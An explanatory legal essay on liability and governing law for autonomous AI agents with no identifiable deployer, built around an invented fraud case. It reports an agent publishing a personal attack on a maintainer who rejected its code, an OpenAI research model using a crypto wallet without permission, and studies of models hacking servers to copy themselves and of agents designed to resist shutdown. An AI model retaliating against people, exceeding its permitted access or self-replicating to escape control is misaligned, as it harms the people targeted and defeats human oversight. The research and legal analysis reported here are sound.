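# Which Law Governs an Autonomous AI Agent with No Identifiable Deployer

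## What an ownerless agent is and how courts choose a law

An AI agent is a computer program, built around an AI model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as browsing websites, writing and running code, using other online services and, in some designs, earning and spending money. Most agents are run by a company or private person who sets them up, pays for the computers they run on and can switch them off. Anyone who loses money through such an agent has an obvious person to sue. An agent is ownerless if a claimant cannot currently hold any identifiable person to account for its acts. Its deployer, the person or organisation that put it into operation, may be in hiding, may have lost control of it or may never have existed.

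An agent is "ownerless" when the claimant cannot identify its owner. Someone may well own it in secret, and one careless withdrawal through a company that keeps customer records could reveal their name and make an ordinary lawsuit possible. Until then, there is what *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls an accountability gap. When the victims live in several countries, courts must also decide who hears the dispute and under which country's law. Nearly all the rules for deciding this start from a person or a place, and an ownerless agent may provide neither.

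### What such an agent runs on

Anyone can start an agent by downloading and running an AI model with open weights, meaning that its numerical parameters have been published. The company that trained the model usually does not know who has a copy and cannot recall the copies.

Holding money is harder, since banks want to identify their customers. An agent can avoid this by using a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in common. In Bitcoin, the oldest example, every participating computer holds a complete copy, no copy is the master, and anybody can join by downloading the software. This description comes from *Digital assets and ETDs in private international law* (2024), a call for evidence by the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales (ETDs are electronic trade documents). Moving assets out of a blockchain wallet requires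 its private key, a secret number. The network checks only the key, so a program can hold money on the same terms as a person. Lawyers call the exclusive practical ability to use and transfer a digital asset "control", and many new laws treat it as the counterpart of possession.

Ether is the native unit of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and no company issues or backs it. A stablecoin is a token designed to keep a steady value, typically one dollar. Some stablecoins use an algorithm to do this, while others rely on assets held by the issuer, which is a company with an address.

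A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs automatically once its conditions are met. Despite the name, it need not be a contract in the legal sense. According to *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), nobody can alter or end it after its release, including the person who released it, unless the code allows that. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) contrasts these deterministic programs with AI agents, which interpret ordinary language, work from incomplete information, choose whom to deal with and may change their plans. So if an agent sells something through a smart contract and the buyer is cheated, the payment probably followed the code, which anyone could have read, and the problem lies in what the agent told the buyer beforehand.

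A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a body whose rules and treasury run on smart contracts, usually with votes by its token holders. The Law Commission found that DAOs have no standard form, with some adopting a legal structure and others deliberately avoiding one. Much of the legal thinking that bears on ownerless agents began with DAOs. It applies imperfectly to these agents because a DAO has human members and an ownerless agent may have none.

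Independence from a deployer comes in degrees. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ordinary case, in which a sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computing and means of payment, and can shut it down by withdrawing them. An agent that earns its own income no longer needs the sponsor's money, but its host can still shut it down. Only an agent that also spreads across several hosts, and adapts when one of them closes its account, is beyond the control of any single company.

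### Hidden deployers, powerless deployers and agents started by agents

An AI agent is not a legal person, as Hu and Rong point out, so a claimant must sue a human being or an organisation instead. People who write about agents "without owners" tend to conflate several reasons why there might be no one to sue.

Some agents have a deployer who hides their identity but may still collect the profits. Existing liability law covers this case, since fraud committed through software is still fraud. But the claimant lacks evidence of who the deployer is. This makes it hard to choose a court, because the general rule sends claimants to the defendant's home court, and the claimant doesn't know where that is. English judges often face this problem. The Law Commission's *Digital assets and (electronic) trade documents in private international law* (2025) counts at least 22 cases in which they allowed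 claimants to serve crypto claims abroad. Typically, the victim of a fraud or hack sued "persons unknown" but mainly wanted an order against an exchange that might be able to identify the defendant or freeze the tokens.

When the deployer is known but can no longer control the agent, the problem is almost the opposite. The claimant has the deployer's name, address and home court, but it is uncertain whether she is liable for acts she could not prevent. That may depend on whether releasing the agent was itself careless. It is also unclear what a court could usefully order. A court can make her pay from her own funds, but ordering her to stop the agent or empty its wallet achieves little if she lacks the means. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes how a deployer can lose control. The agent generates its private keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor,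 and nobody, including the deployer, can extract them or sign in the agent's place. Hu and Rong conclude that regulators could identify and punish the people who launched a rogue agent and still be unable to halt it.

A deployer has an incentive to claim that she has lost control of the agent, whether or not it is true, so a court would want proof. If the court holds her liable and she can pay, the agent was not ownerless in the sense used here.

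An agent may also be started by another agent, perhaps without anyone deciding to launch it. The legal question is whether the person who deployed the parent also counts as the deployer of its offspring, and of their offspring. Qu and colleagues expect agents to become harder to trace to that person as later generations change their strategies and drift from the original design. Financial links may help, since offspring can share a wallet with the original developer or pay over part of their surplus, and a person who receives a share is a far more promising defendant than one who receives nothing. Those links are missing where each new agent keeps all its earnings. If a court refuses to hold the original deployer responsible for a new agent, that agent never had a deployer, and the claimant is left with its assets and the firms whose services it uses.

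On the day the money disappears a victim cannot tell these situations apart. All of them look like a website and a wallet address.

### Which court, which law, and who will enforce the judgment

Private international law is the set of rules that determine which court hears a private dispute with links to several countries, which country's law that court applies, and whether other countries enforce the judgment. Despite its name, it is mostly national law, and each country has its own version.

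The Law Commission explains it through a road accident. Alice, who lives in England, goes on holiday to Egypt. Bob, an American who lives there, injures her while driving well over the speed limit. She wants compensation.

Alice can always sue Bob in his home court in Egypt. A court in another country will want an adequate link between that country and the case before it summons him. The court that takes the claim must then choose which law to apply. An English judge would follow English procedure on matters such as evidence, but might well decide under Egyptian law whether Bob has to pay. If Alice wins in England but everything Bob owns is in Egypt, an Egyptian court must decide whether to enforce the English judgment, and will do so under Egyptian rules unless a treaty applies. Sensible claimants consider enforcement before they choose a court, because a judgment is of very little use to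 them if nobody will enforce it.

To find the governing law (the law that decides an issue, also called the applicable law), a court first classifies the issue, a step lawyers call "characterisation". The categories that matter here are contract, tort (civil wrongs such as negligence or deceit), property and organisation. The court then applies the rule for that category. Each rule uses a connecting factor, the fact that ties the issue to one country's law. For most torts, this is the place where the damage occurs. If Alice breaks her leg in Cairo and sues Bob for negligence, Egyptian law decides whether he is liable.

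With a few more facts the same accident needs several laws:

- Suppose Bob was Alice's paid guide and she says that he broke the terms of their deal. That is a contract issue. In England and the EU the parties may choose the law themselves, a freedom known as party autonomy. If they did not, a contract for services usually falls under the law of the country where the provider lives.
- If they quarrel over who owns the car, the answer comes from the law of the country where the car is.
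- If Bob was working for a firm, there may be a dispute about whether the firm exists as a legal person, who can act for it and who owes its debts. The law of the organisation settles that. Some countries take it from the place of incorporation and others from the place of the real headquarters.

How a court classifies an issue can determine which law applies. In *Macmillan v Bishopsgate*, an English case reported in 1996, someone had transferred shares in breach of trust. The claimant presented its claim as one of restitution, which would have led to English law. The defendant argued that the issue was which of two competing property rights in the shares took priority, which led to New York law. The judges agreed with the defendant, because they classified the issue actually in dispute and did not rely on the wording of the claim.

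Crypto-tokens have no agreed legal classification yet. The proposals that the Law Commission collects include treating a token as a set of contracts between the network's participants, as an entry in a register, or as something close to a physical object that one possesses through the private key. A court that treats the token as a set of contracts will apply the contract rules, while one that treats it as an object will ask where it is located.

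An English court applies English law unless a party pleads foreign law and proves what it provides, whereas French judges must sometimes raise the question of foreign law themselves. The unknown person behind an agent is unlikely to appear in court to plead foreign law. Victims who sue in London may therefore get English law by default, without anyone going through the steps above.

Courts have long assigned locations to things that have no physical form. They place a debt where the debtor is and a patent where the register is. If a cloud company has split a file across servers in a dozen countries, a court can disregard the servers and look to the company's home. A fully decentralised blockchain has no such company, and every computer on it holds an equally good copy of the ledger. The Law Commission calls this situation "omniterritorial", a word borrowed from the legal scholar Matthias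 Lehmann, because it is connected equally to every country and no one country's law stands out. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) is studying the same weakness in location-based rules. The difficulty can be exaggerated, because most people hold their tokens through exchanges and similar businesses, and the Law Commission stresses that these restore a company in a known place to which a rule can attach.

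When courts cannot use place to choose a law, they fall back on the home of a person, whether the debtor, the cloud provider or the service provider. With an ownerless agent that person is missing too, so most of the usual connecting factors cannot be applied. The place of damage remains more usable because it depends on the victim, who has an address, although it is debatable where a purely financial loss suffered online "occurs".

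### The worked case

The following dispute is invented, and its facts stay the same throughout. An anonymous party released an agent built on an open-weight model. The agent sold a trading service through a smart contract with no governing-law clause, a term naming the country whose law applies. The agent misstated its results and kept the buyers' money.

| Item | Facts |
|---|---|
| Buyers' losses | $150,000 in Germany, $100,000 in England, $50,000 in Texas; $300,000 in all |
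| The agent's wallet | $180,000 in stablecoins, $220,000 in ether; $400,000 in all |
| Where it runs | Rented machines in Finland, in Singapore and in an unknown place |

The wallet holds enough to repay everyone with $100,000 left over, but its stablecoins may be easier to reach than its ether. If the stablecoins have an issuer, the buyers may find a court with power over it, whereas ether has no issuer. If the buyers could reach only the stablecoins and shared them in proportion to their losses, each would get back 60 cents on the dollar before costs. The German buyers would receive $90,000, the English $60,000 and the Texans $30,000.

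Their lawyers can describe the same loss as a breach of a contract with whoever was on the other side of the sale, as deceit, and perhaps as grounds for recovering particular assets from the wallet. Somebody will also ask whether some kind of organisation is behind the agent and owes the debt.

The connecting factors are scattered across several countries. The damage points to Germany, England and Texas, which has its own contract and tort law. The service provider's home is unknown. The agent rents machines in Finland and Singapore, which have no other known link with the sale, and it could be renting elsewhere by next week. The ether is on a ledger with full copies all over the world.

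A person released the agent, so this looks like a hidden deployer. The buyers cannot be sure, because they do not know whether that person still holds the private key, or whether the program that took their money is the original or a later one that the original started.

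## Finding out whether anyone runs the agent

The buyers in the worked case can start with a website, a smart contract and a wallet address. Somebody wrote the code behind them, opened an account for the first machine and sent the wallet its first money, and each of those steps usually leaves a record. Identifying a person from these records does not settle whether that person owes the buyers anything.

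### A search for a hidden operator

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. Scott Shambaugh rejected it, and the agent responded by researching him and publishing a 1,100-word attack on his character. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents unattended, and nobody knew who was running it. Shambaugh described the search for its operator in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog.

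Shambaugh collected the agent's activity records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with a reader's help. MJ Rathbun had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. No human keeps up such a schedule, so the records are good evidence that software did the work. They cannot show whether a person told it to attack him. Shambaugh eventually estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without such an instruction, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a human posing as one.

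About six days after the attack, the operator wrote in anonymously. According to The Shamblog, they had run the agent on a virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the deployer as unknown. Shambaugh still had no name to put on a claim, even though someone had been in charge of the agent the whole time.

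### What each lead can prove

The company that trained the model is usually the easiest party to identify and the one with the least information about who runs the agent. It has no record of people who downloaded open weights. If the agent instead sends its requests to a model on a company's servers, that company has a customer account and payment details. An investigator should therefore establish early whether the model is a downloaded copy or a rented service. MJ Rathbun's operator used several rented services, so each provider would have held only part of the information.

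Evidence about the releaser comes mostly from the dates, account names and writing habits in code history. Shambaugh noticed misspellings in the agent's instruction file that looked human, and saw that the operator's own post had the curly apostrophes of a word processor while the agent's posts had plain ones. Such clues help to separate human text from machine text but rarely identify a person. In a much better test that he proposed, anyone claiming the agent would send him a unique key privately and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the claimant controls the account, even if they remain anonymous. The agent's own statements are weak evidence, since MJ Rathbun wrote at one point that it had deployed itself. Registration schemes could one day show directly whether anyone runs an agent, but *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports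 that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written for AI agents had reached final form.

The first payment into the agent's wallet is often a better lead. Someone normally has to fund a new wallet before it can pay transaction fees, and the ledger records that payment permanently. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can open wallets and move funds without identifying themselves, but if the payment can be traced to an exchange, the exchange may have a copy of the customer's passport.

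That customer is the funder, who need not be the deployer and may even be a victim. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that an internal OpenAI research model, while updating a crypto trading app in June 2026, used a wallet without permission to cover fees on a test network. The tokens were nearly worthless, and OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. An outsider tracing the payment would have reached a wallet whose owner had not authorised it.

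Hosting companies normally know when a customer opened an account, how they paid and where they logged in from. If the agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, the host cannot see what the program is doing but still has the billing record. That record reveals less about the customer if they paid in cryptocurrency, which Qu and colleagues say some cloud services now accept. If the agent broke into the machine, there may be no customer record at all, and the machine's owner is another victim.

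To find out who could change or stop the agent, a programmer can check whether its smart contract lets any address pause or upgrade it. If the agent runs in a sealed processor, the hardware may be able to produce a cryptographic proof that the code running inside matches a published fingerprint, a technique called remote attestation. This is one of the few kinds of evidence that can support a deployer's claim that she cannot reach the keys, because an expert can check the attested code for a back door. The proof does not reveal who started the program. Without attestation, the agent's behaviour may be the best clue. If it stops or moves its money soon after somebody complains, a person is probably watching.

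Regular payments from an agent's wallet to one address suggest that the agent has an owner. A token named after the agent is weaker evidence, because strangers issue coins about anything popular, and a person who made money from the agent's fame may have had no control over it. Somebody created a RATHBUN coin within two hours of Shambaugh's story going viral, and Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely to have made it than the operator.

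### Infrastructural sovereignty

Hu and Rong instead ask who could decisively intervene if the agent had to stop. They use "infrastructural sovereignty" for cases where no single party has the practical power to override a system's continued operation. The word "sovereignty" may mislead, since they mean only that the technology underneath the agent is hard to overrule, not that the agent has any right to rule or to be left alone. They describe six layers.

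| Layer | What it consists of | Why it resists intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Cables, data centres, wireless networks | National law reaches each owner, but the network has spare capacity elsewhere |
| Internet protocols | Shared rules for routing data | Traffic takes another path when one closes |
| Blockchain | Thousands of computers that check and run smart contracts | Nobody can alter a contract alone unless its code allows that |
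| Hardware marketplace | Protocols that pay independent machine owners in tokens | The work can move from one owner to another |
| Sealed processor | A trusted execution environment | The machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside |
| Agent | Model weights, memory and private keys | The agent alone can sign for its assets |

Hu and Rong call the degree to which each layer resists its infrastructural hardness. Hardness rises with the number and spread of the machines, the agent's exclusive control of its keys, and the money it has in reserve. It also rises when no single party can change the code or the network's rules, and when earlier design choices are difficult to reverse. The model's intelligence does not affect hardness. Even a highly intelligent agent is soft if it runs on an ordinary cloud service, because the provider can delete it.

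Hu and Rong argue that accountability "evaporates" through the layers, since each operator can reasonably say that it neither sees nor controls what happens in the layer above. As a description of evidence, this goes too far, because a host that cannot read a program still has a customer. The host can also switch off the machine, since a sealed processor protects the program against inspection and tampering but not against shutdown. Allen and colleagues credit continued availability to blockchains in particular. Hu and Rong themselves accept that a failure at any layer can bring the agent down, and that several parties acting together might manage what none could do alone. So for most agents, hardness is better understood as the number of separate people who would have to cooperate.

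### How ownerless the famous agents were

Truth Terminal is the most cited example. Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, created it as performance art. It ran a social media account, where it asked for and got $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its supporters then launched a token called GOAT, whose total value peaked at about $1 billion. That figure is a poor guide to what the agent could have paid a creditor, because it was a brief market price for a coin other people had issued. Hu and Rong rate Truth Terminal as only partly sovereign because the platform, X, could have suspended its account. A claimant would not call it ownerless, since its creator is a public figure.

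Hu and Rong's other examples include Freysa, an agent that guarded a prize fund while people tried to talk it into paying out. Freysa was independent only in deciding whether to pay, and nobody could change that decision except by persuading it.

The agent tee_hee_he held the credentials for an X account and an Ethereum wallet inside a sealed processor. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), no developer could act as the agent during its run, but the design included a timed release for recovering the credentials. A claimant who needed someone able to hand over the wallet might only have had to wait for that release.

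Spore.fun comes closest to the hard end of the spectrum. It is a platform on which agents issue their own tokens. An agent can create two offspring when its token reaches a valuation of $500,000, and agents that fail destroy themselves. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied the platform as an experiment in whether digital evolution keeps producing novelty when open to the outside world. They write that once an agent is running, even the original developers cannot stop it or read its keys.

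Yet an investigator of Spore.fun would have a named developer, a named host and a group of voters to start with. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) identifies the developer as Marvin Tong of the Phala Network and explains that holders of a parent agent's token vote on the traits of its offspring. Phala advertises that its own servers host the agents. Spore.fun has an identifiable deployer in its developer, but neither the developer nor anyone else controls a particular agent.

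Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, holds that every action of today's agents ultimately depends on a human who has the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. Spore.fun and tee_hee_he are counterexamples only with respect to the keys. Xu is right on the broader point, since all of these agents, including MJ Rathbun, had a person somewhere close by.

### Whether an agent can pay its own way

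An agent with no human behind it has to cover its own costs. Qu and colleagues express this as a break-even condition, in which expected revenue must at least equal the combined cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting machines, paying transaction fees and making up for failed attempts. An agent that falls short needs a sponsor, whose payments leave records.

The examples they collected by April 2026 are modest. One agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also quote a running cost of roughly one dollar an hour for a cheap model, or $168 a week. If both figures applied to the same agent, its weekly profit would be about $32. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, on which the best agent had completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard.

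That result dates from 2025, and newer models may do much better. But even a high score would not show that an agent could support itself, because the index measures the quality of the work, not the cost of producing it or the difficulty of finding clients. An agent might improve its work by renting a stronger model from that model's developer, but it would then depend on a company that can close its account, and lose some of the independence that open weights would provide.

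Many crypto agents have relied on selling tokens instead, and that income has shrunk. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025, since updated by its authors) reports that the combined value of AI-agent tokens fell from $23.12 billion in March 2025 to $15.19 billion in August 2026. The median token is now worth $234,397, down from $5.2 million at the earlier count, partly because the later count includes more small projects. That median is less than half of what a Spore.fun agent needs to reproduce, though the two valuations are calculated slightly differently. Dormant is now the most common status among these tokens.

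Long-running agents don't show much initiative yet, either. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six of them and sorted their chat messages by what prompted them. Nearly all the early messages were reactions to humans. Later, more were reactions to other agents, but messages that an agent started on its own remained few. An unknown agent that has run for months with no visible income probably has somebody paying for it.

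### Whether an agent can copy itself

Earning money is not enough for an agent to survive if one host can shut it down by closing its account. According to Qu and colleagues, an agent can last only if new copies appear faster than people take old ones down.

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models could copy themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B succeeded 50% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B 90%, according to bernardogv's summary in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes another of Pan's studies, in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed".

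Black and colleagues (2025) built a test suite, RepliBench, that divides the task into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven leading models through the suite. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found them good at obtaining computing power but weak at installing themselves and keeping their access, and none could do every part. AISI acknowledges that passing each part separately would not prove that a model could do the whole job.

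Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, then tested the whole job. They work at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Their agents had to break into a server and leave a complete, working copy of an open-weight model on it. Setting aside the runs in which a model refused, the results from one server were:

| Model | Successful runs | Rate |
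|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |

The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and, with no human help after the first instruction, spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy.

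These conditions made self-copying easier. The researchers told the models to copy themselves, chose the targets, gave each target a single easy weakness and installed no defences. Air and colleagues say they measured ability, not inclination. The experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents acting on their own. If they are right, a person will have released the typical self-copying agent, and that person will be very hard to find.

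More recently, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could write a self-copying program, counting a success only if the copy's own copy worked. Five flagship models succeeded, as did two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. None of the eighteen smaller or compressed models run on the researchers' own equipment did. Anthropic warned in October that self-replicating AI is close. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers this threat less novel than it seems.

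In late 2026, an open-weight model that fits on a single data-centre graphics processor can write a program that copies itself. In about a third of attempts, it can also take over a poorly protected machine and set up a working copy of itself there. Larger open-weight models than the ones Air and colleagues tried are available, so these results probably understate what such models can do. No known agent yet does all this unprompted while paying its bills and surviving attempts to remove it. Qu and colleagues knew of no complete example in April, and the later experiments tested copying but not earning money. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with crypto, but treat which of these threats are realistic as an open research question.

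For now, it is sensible to start by assuming that an unknown agent has a person secretly running it. This assumption will become less reliable as models improve.

### A checklist for calling an agent ownerless

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | The worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone shown control since the launch? | A key posted on request, an edit to the code, a sudden stop | Nobody so far |
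| Who released the code and the contract? | Code history, the address that created the contract | An anonymous party |
| Who sent the first money? | The ledger, then an exchange's customer records | Not yet traced |
| Who rents the machines? | Hosting accounts and payments | Hosts in Finland and Singapore should know their customer; the third location is unknown |
| Can any known person pause or change the agent? | The contract's code, remote attestation | No known person; an expert has yet to read the contract |
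| Who takes money out? | Repeated payments to one address | No known recipient |

A claimant can fairly call an agent ownerless after making a reasonable effort to follow each of these leads and finding nobody who runs it. The claimant should date that conclusion, because a single later reply from a hosting company can identify who does.

The buyers have no defendant today, so for them the agent is provisionally ownerless. They have not yet heard from the two known hosts or traced the first payment. The money left in the wallet could mean that nobody holds the private key, since a thief who had it would have had good reason to take the money. It could equally mean that someone is waiting for the victims to give up, or that the agent needs the money for rent. If the Finnish and Singaporean accounts are both under false names and the first payment does not identify anyone, the buyers will have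 to plan as if no deployer will ever be found.

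## Deciding who can be sued for what the agent did

The buyers would most naturally sue the person who released the agent. They cannot name that person, but courts in some countries would let them start a claim against "persons unknown" while they keep looking. Their lawyers will also want a defendant who can be identified and has money to pay damages. The candidates are anyone who shared in running the agent, the programmers whose code it uses, the company that trained the model, the firms that rent out the machines it runs on and, if a court would allow it, the agent itself.

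### Token holders and voters

When several people run a business together, the law often makes each of them liable for its debts. Claimants in the United States have used this rule against DAOs, and two of the three leading cases originated with the same company.

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, which ran a platform where users could bet on crypto prices with borrowed money. The company held administrator keys that let it update the code, pause trading and access the funds. In August 2021 it handed the platform to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. On a public call, Kistner said the attraction was that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be nothing they could do, "because we've given it all to the community".

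The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets in the United States, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for running an unregistered exchange. The founders settled with the agency the same day, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023). The CFTC described the DAO as an unincorporated association made up only of the token holders who had voted. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that the DAO was an association, which the statute allows the agency to sue. The penalty was $643,542, along with permanent trading and registration bans (McGinley, *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*, 2023). Nobody had appeared to defend the DAO, so the judge took the agency's factual allegations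 as true. For that reason, Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* calls the ruling a weak precedent.

In November 2021 a hacker sent a phishing email to one of the platform's developers, obtained his private key and took about $55 million. The DAO approved a plan to compensate customers, but the victims alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen victims, who had lost $1.7 million in total, sued for negligence in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), before the US District Court for the Southern District of California.

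California law rarely allows a negligence claim for purely financial loss, but the court found a close enough relationship between the DAO and its users to make an exception. The platform existed to serve them, hackers had already attacked it three times, and its creators had told users not to worry about theft. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, whether or not they meant to be, and a creditor can demand the partnership's whole debt from any one of them. The court reasoned that everyone who held the DAO's token was a partner, so Kistner and two investment firms stayed in the case. It dismissed the claims against two of the founders' companies because nothing suggested that they held tokens. It also dismissed the claims against Bean, though it had found the partnership allegations against him adequate.

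Taken literally, that rule makes any victim who held the token a partner, liable for the other victims' losses. The Northern District of California took a narrower view of who counts as a partner in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). Lido pools its customers' ether to earn rewards from the Ethereum network. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens, sold them at a loss and sued over the sale of unregistered securities. One of Lido's three founders lives in Cyprus, another in the Cocos Islands, and the third is hard to find, so Samuels also sued four investment firms as partners. He argued that the partners were those able to take a meaningful part in running the DAO. Judge Vince Chhabria kept Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly in the case because each had taken part in Lido's decisions or announced that it would. He dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures because the complaint showed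 only that it had bought tokens.

The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* quotes Miles Jennings of a16z Crypto complaining that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the release of Robot Ventures, and a16z Crypto belongs to Andreessen Horowitz, one of the losing defendants. Still, both partnership rulings came before any trial. Both judges assumed that the claimants' allegations were true, and Chhabria left open whether the evidence would show a wider or narrower partnership than the one Samuels described. Alleged partners may also struggle to move such cases into private arbitration. Mealey's *9th Circuit* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court rejected one attempt because the people seeking arbitration had waited too long and had not signed the arbitration agreement.

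Dolphin, a company appearing on Lido's behalf, argued that Lido was only software that ran without human management. Judge Chhabria rejected this because, on the facts alleged, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. The agent in the worked case has a treasury but no known votes or staff, so Dolphin's argument would fit the agent much better than Lido. A partnership also needs at least two people. If one person released the agent alone, there is no partnership, because the buyers did not become co-owners by paying for a service.

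The theory might work against the community around an agent, since a claimant could argue that the token holders who vote on Spore.fun are running a business together. People who hold a coin that strangers named after a famous agent are much less exposed to such a claim, because they have no say in what the agent does.

Chhabria's second answer to Dolphin was that, even if anyone could copy Lido's code, Samuels was suing the people who operated one particular copy. An open-weight agent should be treated the same way. Unfortunately for the buyers, that means the person to sue is whoever released their agent, and that person is unknown.

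### Programmers who wrote the code

English courts have come close to deciding whether programmers owe duties to the people who use their software. A company called Tulip Trading had lost access to bitcoin that it said it owned, and argued that the developers who maintain four bitcoin networks should write a software patch to restore that access. A High Court judge saw no serious issue to try, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in *Tulip v Van der Laan* (2023). According to Cleary Gottlieb's *English Court of Appeal* (2023), the result is that developers might owe bitcoin owners fiduciary duties (duties to act loyally in someone else's interests), which might include writing the patch.

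The appeal judges decided only that the point was arguable. As the law firm White & Case noted, they left the question of whether any such duty exists for trial. No trial has decided it. Wright lost his credibility in March 2024, when the High Court found in a separate case that he had not invented Bitcoin.

Even a victory for Tulip would be hard for the buyers to use. Tulip claimed that it could not access coins it owned. The buyers handed their money over, so they would first have to show that they still own what is in the agent's wallet. They would also need developers who are able to help. If nobody can alter the agent's smart contract, a court order to patch it would be useless. The alternative is a change to Ethereum that moves one wallet's ether, but the developers who wrote it could not make thousands of independent operators install it.

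There is also a policy objection. Lawyers quoted by New Law Journal (2023) warned that if Tulip won, anyone who had ever contributed open-source code might owe duties to all its users and could face billion-dollar claims from strangers. Someone who wrote a library that an agent loads has even less to do with the victim than Bitcoin's developers had with Tulip. Whoever wrote the agent's own contract is a better person to sue, but in the worked case that is probably the releaser. Programmers can also be prosecuted, as they were over the crypto mixer Tornado Cash, but a conviction does not by itself repay anyone.

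### The company that trained the model

The model's developer is a tempting defendant because it is usually a real company with an address. In the European Union, a claimant would look first to the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which counts software as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but they need not prove carelessness. The directive applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces.

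The directive is designed to give the victim somebody to sue. Suppose a household robot made in China floods a flat in Berlin. The tenant can claim from the manufacturer and, if faulty software caused the flood, from the company that supplied the software. Because the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the firm that stores and ships the robot is liable. If she cannot identify any of these in the EU, she can ask the shop to name one of them or its own supplier, and the shop is liable if it does not do so within a month. An online marketplace can be liable on the same terms as the shop if an ordinary consumer would think the marketplace was the seller.

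None of this helps the buyers in the worked case. The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work. It does not cover money paid to a fraudster or companies' own losses, so the German buyers must rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made causation easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) calls the withdrawal a significant retreat.

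If the agent had wiped the buyers' family photographs, they would have suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and the next question would have been whether the open weights were exempt. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a model is exempt. A company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid services is harder to classify, since the directive treats even free supply as commercial if it happens in the course of business. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) adds that supplying software in return for personal data sometimes counts as commercial.

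A developer that falls outside the exemption can still avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in the design of the agent someone else built around its model. The builder would then be liable as the manufacturer. If the builder is anonymous and the agent reached its customers through a smart contract, there may be no importer, warehouse or shop to hold liable instead.

The directive's three-year period for suing starts only once the victim knows, or ought to know, whom to sue, although the right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. A deployer who stays hidden for six years can therefore still face a claim. The directive also lets each member state set up a compensation scheme, preferably not publicly funded, for victims who have nobody left to sue or whose defendants are insolvent. Such a scheme would suit cases involving ownerless agents well, but member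 states need not create one, and it would pay only for damage caused by defective products.

Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Labour unions supported the bill and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316*. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

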